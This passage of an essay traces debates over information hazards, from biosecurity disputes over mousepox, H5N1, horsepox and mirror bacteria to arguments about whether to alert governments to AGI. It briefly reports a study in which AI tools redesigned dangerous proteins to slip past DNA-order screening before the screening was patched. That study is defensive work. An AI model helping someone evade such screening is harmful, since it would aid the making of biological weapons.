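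Shortly before the paper was published, one of the researchers mentioned the mousepox result to *New Scientist* in an interview about something else. Critics accused the team of giving terrorists a roadmap. Researchers working on defences also used the paper. *Scientists research antidotes to super mousepox virus* (CIDRAP News, 2003) reported that a group in St Louis had made a similar virus and found two combinations of treatments that protected mice from it. Lewis and colleagues report no misuse of the result, though an attacker who learned from it would have had no reason to disclose that.

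The bird flu case began in September 2011, when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached a similar result with a different experiment. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and the press covered the story eagerly.

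The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity what to do about the two papers. The board had no legal power over either journal. Epstein (2025) reports in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board recommended publishing both papers without the details that would help someone misuse them. (Lewis and colleagues write that the board recommended against publication, but Epstein quotes the board's wording.) *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes the plan as still giving authorised researchers the full papers.

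The plan failed because nobody had a way to carry it out. Ken Berns, a board member, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for sending the details to the people who needed them, and that no agency was willing to take on the job. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) called for full publication. In March the board looked at revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, unanimously on one and by 12 votes to 6 on the other. By then its members also thought the work was less dangerous than it had first seemed.

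Supporters of full publication argued that health officials needed to know which mutations to watch for in wild birds. Their opponents thought the researchers had created a risk that might never have arisen naturally. Lewis and colleagues consider this argument largely unresolved. In any case, the board could have kept secret only the details, because Fouchier had said publicly that such a virus was possible before the board saw either paper.

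In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, type H, which they believed no existing antitoxin could neutralise. They themselves asked to publish without releasing its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because there was no treatment. The precaution also meant that few other laboratories could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received the strain, they found that the toxin resembled known types and that an existing antitoxin worked against it.

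Withholding the sequence had therefore prolonged a false alarm. It also left the original team with little competition. Lewis and colleagues quote a commentary in which the microbiologist Paul Keim calls it unethical to impede rival researchers "for personal, professional, or commercial motives".

### What Lewis and colleagues propose

Lewis and colleagues want scientists to look for information hazards before they do the work, rather than when they have the results or are about to publish. A late attempt at secrecy can backfire, since a public dispute shows attackers which approaches experts fear.

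Biosecurity researchers suggest several ways to judge a planned experiment. A result is more dangerous if it would add a lot to what is already widely available, supply the hardest missing piece of the knowledge needed for an attack, or make up for something attackers lack, such as money or skill. Scientists should also consider future technology, because a harmless fact may become useful to an attacker once a laboratory technique gets cheaper.

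Next, they ask who would use the information. If the only plausible adversaries are a few sophisticated states, scientists can share anything easy to discover, since those states probably know it already. If there are many unskilled adversaries, most of them may never make even an easy discovery alone. This question is close to asking how much a disclosure adds to what an adversary would have done anyway, and the break-even condition also depends on that.

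On this basis they lean towards at least limited disclosure for botulinum toxin H, which would make a poor weapon of mass destruction. They set a higher bar for mousepox, because vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation and because the mousepox paper supplied more of what an attacker would need to know. The second reason is sound. The first is weaker, because the break-even condition does not depend on severity. Severity does matter when weighing the risk against benefits unrelated to defence, such as a better way to control mice.

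Finally, Lewis and colleagues propose disclosing information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors. A journal might check who is asking for the data. Scientists might publish a finding without pointing out how someone could misuse it, or leave out the practical know-how that papers seldom include anyway. This can be hard with bird flu, because Lewis and colleagues count nature as one of the bad actors, and secrecy that hinders a terrorist also hinders the people watching for a natural pandemic.

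American policy has moved towards earlier review. In 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services set seven conditions for funding this kind of H5N1 research. One was that the virus could arise through natural evolution, which Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers the most important. Another was that the researchers would share their findings widely, so the department was choosing which experiments to fund rather than which results to hide. Epstein criticizes the government's 2024 policy for dropping the No Blue Sky principle. That policy also covers only government-funded research, and *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* puts the government's share of American life science funding at less than half.

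### Horsepox

The best-known privately funded case is horsepox. In 2016 David Evans's team at the University of Alberta made the virus from synthetic DNA, with money from Tonix, a company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox doesn't make people ill and has apparently died out in nature. But it is closely related to smallpox, which WHO declared eradicated in 1980 and which officially survives in only two laboratories.

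American rules would not have required a security review even if the work had been done in the United States. Lentzos (2018), in *How do we control dangerous biological research?*, points out that horsepox was not on the list of restricted germs and that the rules did not apply to privately funded research. Evans sat on WHO's advisory committee for smallpox research, but the committee learned of the experiment only after he had finished it, according to Inglesby (2018) in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*. Two leading journals rejected the paper, but *PLOS One* published it in January 2018 after an internal committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

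Specialists disagreed about how much the horsepox paper would help anyone make smallpox. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, concluded that such work would remain technically difficult even after publication, which would rule out some attackers. Inglesby thought the horsepox paper made the work easier, and argued that Evans could have studied the vaccine without publishing how he made the virus. Inglesby adds that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would have shared its own horsepox sample, while Lentzos reports that the agency would not let the team use that sample commercially. Both may be right if the agency would have shared the sample only for research, which would have been of limited use to Tonix.

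The biologist Kevin Esvelt was more concerned about the news coverage of horsepox. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), he notes that experts in synthetic biology already knew that making a large poxvirus was possible, because other teams had assembled far larger genomes. Most people would not have made the connection between synthetic yeast chromosomes and deadly viruses by themselves, but the news articles spelled it out for them. In Bostrom's terms, the coverage was an attention hazard.

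The dates support Esvelt's emphasis on coverage. Evans described the experiment at a WHO meeting in November 2016, Tonix issued a press release the following March, and *Science* brought the story to a wide audience in July 2017. If *PLOS One* had refused the paper six months later, it would have withheld only the method, because the idea was already public.

Esvelt thinks other experts should have advised Evans before the experiment. They might have suggested testing horsepox as a vaccine without mentioning where the virus came from, or demonstrating the technique on a virus with no deadly relative. Esvelt practises some of this restraint himself. He writes that the genetic blueprints of viruses that might kill millions are online, and points out that he deliberately omitted citations. But he still announces, in a journal anyone can read, that such viruses have become easier to make. He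 accepted that drawback to argue for better screening of DNA orders, at a time when about a fifth of the market did not screen them.

In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had made vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, observed that no one seemed to notice this time. By Esvelt's reasoning, fewer people learned of the idea because the news drew little attention. The lack of attention also meant that hardly anyone asked whether the company should have made the virus.

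### The unilateralist's curse

Publishing the horsepox synthesis took only one willing team and one willing journal. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this is a problem even when everyone means well. The person most optimistic about publishing decides for everyone, and is also the person most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

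Suppose several scientists have each discovered the same thing, and publishing it would do harm. Let its true value to the world be −1. Each scientist estimates this value independently, with a random error that follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A scientist wrongly decides to publish if the error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of n scientists publishes is then

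1 − 0.84ⁿ

which gives 58% for five scientists and 82% for ten, although none of them has become any more careless. If five scientists take a vote and all abide by the result, at least three must make the same mistake, and the chance of publication falls to about 3%.

Now suppose that publishing would do good, with a true value of +1. A lone scientist would wrongly keep quiet 16% of the time, but the chance that five scientists would all keep quiet is about 0.01%. So letting each scientist decide whether to publish makes useful findings hard to lose, as well as making harmful ones hard to contain.

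The calculation assumes that the scientists' errors are independent. If all five have read the same briefings and make the same mistake, the chance of publication stays at 16%. It also assumes that they care only about the common good, which may not be true of a team whose sponsor wants to sell a vaccine, or of anyone whose career depends on publishing.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should act alone less often, and instead pool what they know, vote or defer to an institution. Failing that, each could demand a wider margin before acting, in case their own estimate is the most optimistic. In one example with four people, each should act only if the apparent value is at least one standard deviation above zero. American biologists coordinated in a similar way in 1974, when they suspended experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until scientists could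 discuss the risks at a conference at Asilomar, California. They could do this because they were able to discuss their worries openly. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that with an information hazard, explaining the worry may itself reveal the information that people are deciding whether to disclose.

One awkward consequence of the rule is that it would have counted against Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, since most colleagues with access to them presumably thought that leaking was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm historically, if other pressures made people too obedient. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone more strongly and notes that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop somebody else. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So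 Cursed* argues that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the curse, so it is not an inherent flaw in collective action. Bostrom and colleagues agree that this is true of ideally rational people but doubt that real people can do the necessary calculations.

### "Info hazard" as a way to end discussion

If explaining a danger might spread it, people always have an excuse not to explain it. In *Bioinfohazards*, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complain that this had become a habit among effective altruists, a group that tries to use evidence to do the most good and includes many people worried about engineered pandemics. Somebody would call a subject an "info hazard" and the discussion would stop, even when the information was already public. Nobody could ask for the reasons, because those might be info hazards too.

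They accept that sharing can be dangerous, and spend half of their essay on how. The other half lists what silence can cost:

- Researchers cannot prepare for a threat they have never discussed.
- Dangerous work continues because nobody outside the laboratory hears about it.
- Workers who each see only part of a project may not realise that the whole is harmful.
- Talented people stay out of a field that looks empty.
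- Attempts to suppress something make people curious about it.

Their best example of openness helping to catch dangerous work dates from 1972. A graduate student mentioned her laboratory's plan for an experiment with a tumour virus, and another scientist warned her supervisor, Paul Berg, of a danger the laboratory had not fully thought through. The Asilomar conference followed three years later. Their account of H5N1 is less reliable because they describe the board's advice as a government ban.

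Gregory Lewis, the lead author of the 2018 paper, replied to Crawford and colleagues that fear of information hazards is often not the main reason for discretion. Biosecurity is an old field with powerful interests and sensitive politics, so a newcomer who blunders in public may discredit a good idea or offend the officials whose support it needs, even when the subject is safe to discuss. One of the essay's authors answered that some people in the movement seemed to understand the "infohazard meme" better than they understood biology.

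Lewis's reply is plausible, but it makes the complaint more serious. If people say "info hazard" when they mean "this is politically delicate", listeners will think the speakers are keeping a dangerous secret when they are only being tactful. Secrecy and tact call for different remedies, since a tactful person can usually explain the problem in private.

There are probably some claims that nobody should argue about in public. Esvelt writes that one can imagine research ideas so hazardous that sharing them "in any form would be unwise". A critic cannot test that statement without an example, which Esvelt cannot responsibly give. The reasons for secrecy could still be shared in private. Esvelt proposes confidential review by experts from several fields who have no stake in the project, and Lewis advises people to consult somebody else about difficult judgements. Either would let a second person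 check whether the danger is real, which the researchers who withheld the botulinum sequence made difficult.

### Public warnings and restricted details

In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror life. A mirror bacterium would be built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use, which differ from the originals as a left glove differs from a right. The scientists feared that such a bacterium could evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Some of them had worked towards making mirror cells themselves. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe.

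They gave timing as one reason to speak, since nobody was likely to be able to make a mirror bacterium for at least a decade, and scientists and governments could still prevent the danger. The warning was also aimed largely at well-meaning scientists who might have gone ahead without seeing the problem, much like the laboratories that worried the Australian government in 2001. A terrorist who read it would have learned of the danger but could not have acted on it for years.

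In a study of AI and toxins from October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers published a warning but restricted access to data. They showed that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software used by DNA suppliers to screen orders often failed to recognise them. Before publishing in *Science*, the team worked with the software's makers to improve it. The updated versions caught most of the redesigned proteins, though not all.

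The published paper leaves out the most sensitive material. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, holds that material and decides who may see it, with stricter conditions for the more hazardous parts. This system, called tiered access, provides an organisation willing to check applicants and pass on the details, which the H5N1 board lacked in 2012. It will work only as long as the organisation judges applicants well and those it approves don't leak what they receive.

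The same month, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, published a procedure for deciding what to release. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, designed it for their own centre, which studies biological threats but needs rules for work that laboratory policies don't cover. Project leaders answer up to 26 questions, beginning before the project gets approval and ending before publication. They score the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5, and a grid turns the two scores into one of four recommendations:

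| Level of risk | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restriction |
| Intermediate | Publish, but leave out hazardous methods or data |
| High | Do the research, but share results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

The scores are less precise than they look. Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid puts a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance, a hundredfold difference, in the same category, and they advise special care with unlikely catastrophes. The centre's managers also make the final decision themselves and consult outside experts only when they choose to. Experts can get the threat wrong too. The paper itself dates the start of al-Qaeda's anthrax programme to 2001, about two years too late, and says the group began culturing the bacterium, which is doubtful.

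In most of these cases, biosecurity specialists told governments and the public what worried them and argued over whether to withhold the methods. The H5N1 board wanted to remove a few details from two papers, not to hide that bird flu might become contagious. Inglesby and Esvelt wrote openly about engineered pandemics because they wanted governments and funders to act. Discretion about AGI would withhold the warning itself, so biosecurity's usual practice offers little precedent for it.

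Confidential briefings fall between the two, and RAND's third recommendation allows for them. But one expert whom Atanda and colleagues consulted cautioned that the spread of information is very hard to control once a government has it, even when officials are supposed to share it only with people who need to know.

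## How the reasoning reached AGI policy

The biosecurity specialists who argued about bird flu and the people who worried about AGI often knew one another, and some worked in the same building. AI researchers openly borrowed biosecurity's ideas about publishing research. But based on the written record, the case for not alerting governments to AGI seems to have come mostly from thinking about arms races.

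### One institute, two fields

Biosecurity and AI policy researchers met mainly at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed until it closed in 2024. Gregory Lewis and Piers Millett worked there on biosecurity. Allan Dafoe led its work on AI governance, the study of how institutions should steer AI, and later wrote with Toby Shevlane about when publishing research helps attackers. Anders Sandberg is the clearest personal link between the two fields. He wrote about the unilateralist's curse with Bostrom and about information hazards in biotechnology with Lewis, and Bostrom thanks him for comments on a 2017 paper about openness in AI.

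Others moved between the fields. Jason Matheny once worked at the institute, later founded a Georgetown University centre on emerging technology, and became president of RAND, where researchers wrote the disclosure procedure with four levels of risk. But people interested in both subjects were not always discreet. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism* quotes Matheny and two co-authors as writing that biological technology, with AI's help, "has made it simpler than ever to produce diseases", which is very similar to what Zawahiri remembered his enemies saying.

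The Future of Humanity Institute did not try to hide the subject from governments either. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) describes a recommended grant of $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre that would develop AI policies for governments and industry to enact. The institute's research agenda on AI governance listed "shifts and volatility in national power" and an AI race that sacrifices safety among the problems to study. The institute complained that government leaders were asking for guidance while scholars neglected the subject. Such documents tended to use the term "advanced AI" rather than "AGI", but a wish to sound respectable would explain that choice just as well as fear of a race.

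The dates are also evidence that AGI writers did not simply borrow the reasoning from biosecurity. Tomasik applied the term "information hazard" to AGI in 2013, five years before Lewis and colleagues published their paper on biotechnology. Both took the term from Bostrom, who had used biological examples to explain it. Some biosecurity reasoning therefore came with the term, and people could pick it up without meeting a biosecurity specialist.

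### Al-Qaeda's message as a teaching example

Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) wrote *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* for people new to the field, and Zawahiri's message is their first example of how information can cause harm. This version of the guidance is for a pandemics course from BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that also teaches AI safety. Bakerlee and Alexanian repeat Zawahiri's account of why al-Qaeda became interested in germ weapons without mentioning any of the reasons to doubt it.

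They also work through a calculation about timing. Suppose that an unknown weapon design accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and that people will rediscover it and discuss it widely in ten years anyway. Publicising it today would expose the world to it for 30 years instead of 20. If risk grows in proportion to time, the design's contribution rises by half, from 5% to 7.5% of the original total. (Bakerlee and Alexanian call this 2.5 percentage points of extra risk, which would be right only if a catastrophe were otherwise certain.)

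People who wanted to keep quiet about AGI reasoned in much the same way. They expected governments to find out eventually but thought later was better. The calculation leaves out what defenders could do with ten more years' notice. Bakerlee and Alexanian consider that benefit separately and expect it to be small in many cases, because weaknesses in biological systems are much harder to patch than those in software. With AGI, the main dispute is over what governments would do with the extra years.

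No published text appears to use Zawahiri's message to argue for silence about AGI. Bakerlee and Alexanian apply it only to biology, and they discuss AI only as a tool that might help people make germ weapons. In CTC Sentinel, Bergen asks whether the history of hype about terrorist weapons holds lessons for today, but he too writes about terrorists using AI, not governments building AGI.

Bakerlee and Alexanian come closest to the topic of AGI when they say that researchers who sounded the alarm about nuclear weapons in the 1940s may have accelerated the arms race. They link to an essay on Szilard that its author meant as a lesson for people working on AI. Their reading list also includes the information hazard policy of Conjecture, an AI company, so in both cases people in biosecurity were learning from work on AI.

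The claim that al-Qaeda's files influenced AGI policy is an inference from who knew whom. Somebody may well have compared AGI with al-Qaeda's germ weapons in conversation, but people who consider a subject too dangerous to discuss publicly leave few records of what they say about it in private.

### The LessWrong exchange

In December 2013 Tomasik posted his essay on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early debate about AI safety took place. The Center on Long-Term Risk now hosts the essay. A friend had raised the worry that publicity might start the race earlier.

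One reader asked whether Tomasik had really published an idea while wondering in the same post if people should discuss it publicly. Another replied that a LessWrong post was hardly a campaign aimed at officials. Tomasik said that opinion in two earlier private conversations had favoured sharing it with this audience, and that telling governments was a separate decision that would need careful agreement. It wasn't obvious to Tomasik that telling them would be harmful, since they might restrain a free-for-all among private developers.

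Other readers anticipated much of the later debate. One thought most governments were only starting to notice the internet and might overlook AGI until it was too late for them to build it first. "If this seems to be happening, we should probably encourage it," the reader wrote. Another pointed out that nobody can warn of AI's dangers "without bragging of their power", the same difficulty Campos described nine years later.

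The economist James Miller posted extracts from his book *Singularity Rising*. In one, an American president orders the bombing of Chinese AI laboratories because they are on track to finish a few months before the American project. The book had come out the year before, so any defence official could already have read its sensational account of why AGI might be worth a war.

Tomasik's gut feeling that talking was not too risky rested partly on the difficulty of containing the idea. In the version on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, he also argues that governments cannot design inspections or restrictions for a technology they know nothing about. Governments that think about AGI decades in advance can also take time to negotiate, because a delay would do them little harm, whereas those that hear late may panic. This is a good argument for warning early, but it becomes weaker as AGI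 gets closer.

Tomasik also noticed that analysts of military arms races rarely worry about discussing them in public, but saw that this evidence was flawed because analysts who do worry would say nothing. The comparison was always with military rivalry. The essay mentions biological weapons only in connection with arms control, and neither Tomasik nor the readers mentioned al-Qaeda.

### Bostrom on openness

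Bostrom was the person most likely to turn the theory of information hazards into a rule against telling governments about AGI. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, his 2017 paper on what AI developers should share, does not propose such a rule or use the term "information hazard".

His main worry was about sharing scientific results and source code. If everybody has the same algorithms, more developers will be close to the front when somebody builds a superhuman system. Suppose an otherwise finished system needs six more months of work to make it safe. A developer who is a year ahead can do that work and stay in front, but one who is a month ahead would lose the lead by doing it, perhaps to somebody who will skip it. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

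Telling people what AI can do and what to expect next is a different kind of openness, much closer to warning a government. Bostrom thought its effects were mixed. It would help societies prepare and could bring more money into safety research where the danger was greatest. It would also show a government when and where to step in if it wanted to take over the leading project. He acknowledged that in the race model he had published with Armstrong and Shulman, knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous on average.

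He tentatively concluded that it would probably be good on balance for a wide range of people to have more foresight, at least for getting whoever controls AI to use it for the common good. A government takeover could be good or bad, depending partly on who would otherwise control the technology.

Bostrom comes closest to the idea of discretion when he remarks that some people might disclose things only to audiences they consider constructive. He doesn't take a side on this. Technocrats might favour it, he writes, because they think public argument over genetically modified crops in Europe held up useful technology. Believers in direct democracy would reply that the stakes are too high to leave the decisions to programmers, executives and government insiders.

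Bostrom's one comparison with biosecurity practice supports involving outsiders. Developers soon find out whether an AI system works but get much less feedback about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. In a footnote, he suggests a parallel with the epidemiologists who questioned flu researchers' experiments on making viruses more transmissible.

Not everyone agreed with him about how open AI research should be. In *Clopen AI*, which discussed the paper before its journal publication, Krakovna (2016) wrote that the AI safety community was divided and that many people were justifiably afraid that secrecy would concentrate control of AGI.

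People were also publicly discussing an AI race by then. *AI Nationalism*, an essay the investor Ian Hogarth published on his own website in June 2018, predicted an arms race between countries that could shorten the time to AGI. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which shared a best-paper prize at a conference on AI and ethics, came closer to Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard. It treated talk of a race, as well as an actual race, as a possible danger. Even so, the paper discussed the danger openly.

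### Private documents

In 2019 a LessWrong user asked who was thinking about global coordination on AI, and where. A source told the user that there was a fair amount of private discussion about AGI strategy and governance. Much of it took a long time to turn into a book or paper, and people kept some of it private because they worried about information hazards and the unilateralist's curse.

The user later saw a small sample of these documents. All of them seemed to assume that developers could make AGI both safe and competitive by spending a reasonable amount on safety, so the main task was to make sure they spent it. Technical researchers were increasingly saying that even the largest feasible amount might not be enough, and that the world might have to slow or stop AI. The policy and technical groups needed each other's conclusions but were working from opposite assumptions, and secrecy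 had made this harder to notice.

This is the best evidence that people in AI governance withheld their work as an information hazard, but it is weak. The user read some of the documents but only heard second-hand why they were kept private, and did not say what made them hazardous. They might have contained claims about AGI's power, or merely candid remarks about particular companies. Nothing in the account suggests that the worry came from biology.

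One participant in the discussion considered these concerns legitimate but wanted the field to decide quickly how to approach the public and policymakers. They argued that good policy would take a long time to develop and that the hazardous ideas were becoming public within a few years anyway. Other organisations, which might not care about catastrophic risks, were already trying to shape AI policy. By this reasoning, silence would help only for a limited time, and if the field waited too long, others would explain AGI to the government first.

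### GPT-2 and the rules for publishing

AI laboratories had meanwhile begun to withhold technical details. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model and releasing a much smaller one because of "concerns about malicious applications". It feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk.

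OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker before telling the public. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which argued for releasing the model, took its title from the same field, where a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before anyone has a fix. OpenAI's plan resembled the US biosecurity board's proposal for bird flu, since both would have announced a result and withheld the details, but OpenAI's language suggests that it was thinking of software.

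Over the following months OpenAI released larger versions in stages and had outside groups study them. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute among these groups. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that five other groups had reproduced the full model, and that two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling did so in August. OpenAI had found no malicious use of the released versions, and it released the full model that November.

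The delay may have prevented some misuse, or the model may never have been very dangerous. Either way, OpenAI was not being discreet about what AI could do. It published samples of the model's writing and announced that it considered the model too risky to release. *OpenAI's GPT-2* (Lowe, 2019), written by a former intern at the company, discussed accusations that OpenAI was trying to generate hype. Whatever OpenAI's motives, holding back the model drew attention to its power. Someone who feared that governments would notice AI would have wanted less publicity, even if that meant releasing the model quietly.

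The best-documented borrowing from biosecurity came later, in 2023, and also concerned publication. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues reviewed how biologists, computer security specialists and nuclear scientists handle dangerous findings, and drew up rules for companies trying to build AGI in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. They were following an influential 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which had urged researchers to learn from fields with more experience. They proposed that laboratories answer a questionnaire before publishing, store sensitive findings in private repositories with a record of the date, and set up boards to review catastrophic risks.

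Part of their argument goes beyond technical details. They count hype as a harm because it can draw more developers into the race and push the leaders to hurry. They think GPT-3 spread faster partly because of the publicity around its release, and that ChatGPT probably increased both hype and the pace of the field. But they say Microsoft's Bing Chat made more people aware of the risks, so such publicity could also help.

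Wasil and colleagues point out that a laboratory can publish a finding later but cannot take it back once it is published, which they consider a reason for caution. This is a good rule for publishing a model's design, but it works less well for a warning, because a government that hears about AGI a year too late cannot recover the lost time.

### The advice of December 2022

The plainest published advice against telling the public about AGI risk appeared on 19 December 2022 in the strategy post Campos wrote as simeon_c. Campos was 60% confident that this advice suited short timelines better than long ones, the lowest confidence given for any of the post's eight strategies.

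Besides the difficulty of separating danger from power, Campos gave two reasons against a warning: governments and defence ministries have a poor record of caring whether a powerful technology is dangerous, and they are slow to act. Campos put a 70% chance on national policy having no strong positive effect if AGI came before 2030, since the US government would probably act only with strong public support, and opinion would probably take more than seven years to shift that far. A warning would therefore fail the break-even condition, because Campos expected it to improve safety very little and to make governments noticeably more likely to race.

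One commenter objected to planning around a single date. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so a strategy that helps if it comes early could do more harm if it comes late. The commenter was criticising risky strategies in general, but the objection also applies to staying silent about AGI. If AGI were twenty years away, silence would deprive governments of years of preparation.

A practical case for the advice came up in the comments, where a writer was about to publish a book on uncontrollable AI. The writer argued that progress in AI, not talk of its dangers, makes people want to build AGI, and that it had probably been too late to hide the idea since *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Campos disagreed strongly and urged the writer not to publish before talking to people in industry and government about how little they knew. Campos said that hardly anyone at a recent AI summit had heard of GPT-3,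 and that the largest training runs probably cost no more than $200 million, while even France could put $50 billion into AGI if it chose to. Campos estimated a 50% chance that President Macron would already be racing to build AGI if he understood what it would change.

Campos also explained how warning officials about AGI could lead to a race to build it. Officials would more easily understand that an enemy might misuse AGI than that nobody might be able to control it. They would conclude that China was building bad AGI and that their own country should build safe AGI first. Even officials who understood the danger of losing control might race because they trusted themselves more than their rivals.

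Campos advised silence only toward the general public and encouraged the writer to address scientists instead. Campos also meant the advice for a time when governments knew little about AGI, but that was already changing. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than three weeks earlier, and Campos thought it quite plausible that new products in 2023 would make nearly everyone who mattered aware of AGI.

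### What changed in 2023

Within months, another person who held this view had abandoned it. *We might get lucky with AGI warning shots. Let's be ready* says its writer had been "slightly against talking to governments about AGI" before ChatGPT, for fear that they would invest in AGI and bring it closer. After seeing how people received ChatGPT and the race that followed, the writer now considered talking to governments one of the best ways to avert a catastrophe.

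The writer wanted officials to be ready for a warning shot, an incident in which an AI system frightens people enough to change their minds while there is still time to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had just called on governments in *Time* magazine to shut down all large AI training runs, with no exception for their own militaries. The writer saw no chance of that happening immediately. But an official who had already heard the idea, even one who found it ridiculous, might accept it much faster after a warning shot.

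ChatGPT had already attracted the money and attention that silence was supposed to prevent, so the writer thought a conversation with a minister could add little to the race and might still improve the response. The break-even condition also implies that even a modest improvement in safety justifies a warning once an adversary is very likely to pursue a technology anyway. Campos's advice made the same exception for governments already discussing AGI. The writer did not call the old fear foolish, and neither the writer nor Campos had concluded that attention is harmless.

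It is hard to say how many people changed their minds in this way, because few had written down their earlier view. Silence also had other causes. When the public took an interest in 2023, some LessWrong users complained that their community had no plans ready, but others replied that the field had been tiny and many of its members had expected technical work to matter more than policy.

Some people still had doubts. One critic of campaigns to pause AI development expected some governments to decide that AI was too dangerous to build and others to decide that they should build it first. Another person, drafting comments on AI policy, was unsure whether to mention AGI at all. A third replied that governments already believed in AI and were doing most of what someone who wanted to speed up AGI would ask, so explaining AGI could hardly make things much worse.

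By 2026 some people in the field were saying the opposite of what Campos had advised. *The current bottleneck is political will* argued that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had briefly caught policymakers' attention, that policymakers were still worried about the wrong risks, and that this was the time to alert them to the right ones. Its author, who runs a think tank that does this kind of work, tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

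## How governments came to take AGI seriously, 2016 to 2026

Many of the advocates who began briefing governments in 2023 thought that ChatGPT had already alerted officials. The last ten years allow a rough check of whether warnings drew governments towards AGI, or whether demonstrations, products or rival states did, because officials should have moved after whatever drew them. The check is only rough because these things often arrived within weeks of one another, and officials rarely explain what changed their minds.

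### AlphaGo and the first national plans

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. That October the White House published the report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which discussed AGI and the intelligence explosion. The report agreed with most private-sector experts that AGI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about it should have "little impact on current policy".

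Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, the same year Elon Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon. American officials had therefore heard that AGI might be both dangerous and powerful, the combination that later worried Campos. They thought it was far off, and neither raced to build it nor prepared for it. This is only one case, but it suggests that claims about AGI's power have little effect on officials until they also believe AGI is near.

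In July 2017 China's State Council issued a national AI plan. China would draw level with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth a trillion yuan (about $150 billion). Two professors who had advised the government told the *New York Times* that AlphaGo's victory had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. The professors had some contact with the people who decided, so their account is better evidence of AlphaGo's influence than the timing alone. But the State Council had already listed AI as a priority in its "Internet Plus" programme of July 2015, eight months before the match, so AlphaGo at most strengthened an interest that China already had.

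The American reports may also have helped persuade China to invest in AI, even though the US government had dismissed AGI. The Chinese plan stated that the major developed countries were treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and national security, and the White House had just published two documents that looked like such a strategy. Warnings about AGI played no visible part in China's decision. The plan deals with factories, hospitals, cities and the armed forces.

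The plan alarmed Americans in turn. In 2018 Congress created a national security commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. It reported in 2021 that the United States was not prepared to compete in AI and recommended raising federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 28 April 2023, the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party called for attention to the development of AGI and for guarding against its risks. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", so the Politburo may have had chatbots in mind. British and American officials acted a few months later, after public warnings about AI as well as ChatGPT's release. An open letter in March had asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs, and in May hundreds of researchers and executives had signed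 a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and the results of safety tests. Days later Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China signed a declaration that such systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute.

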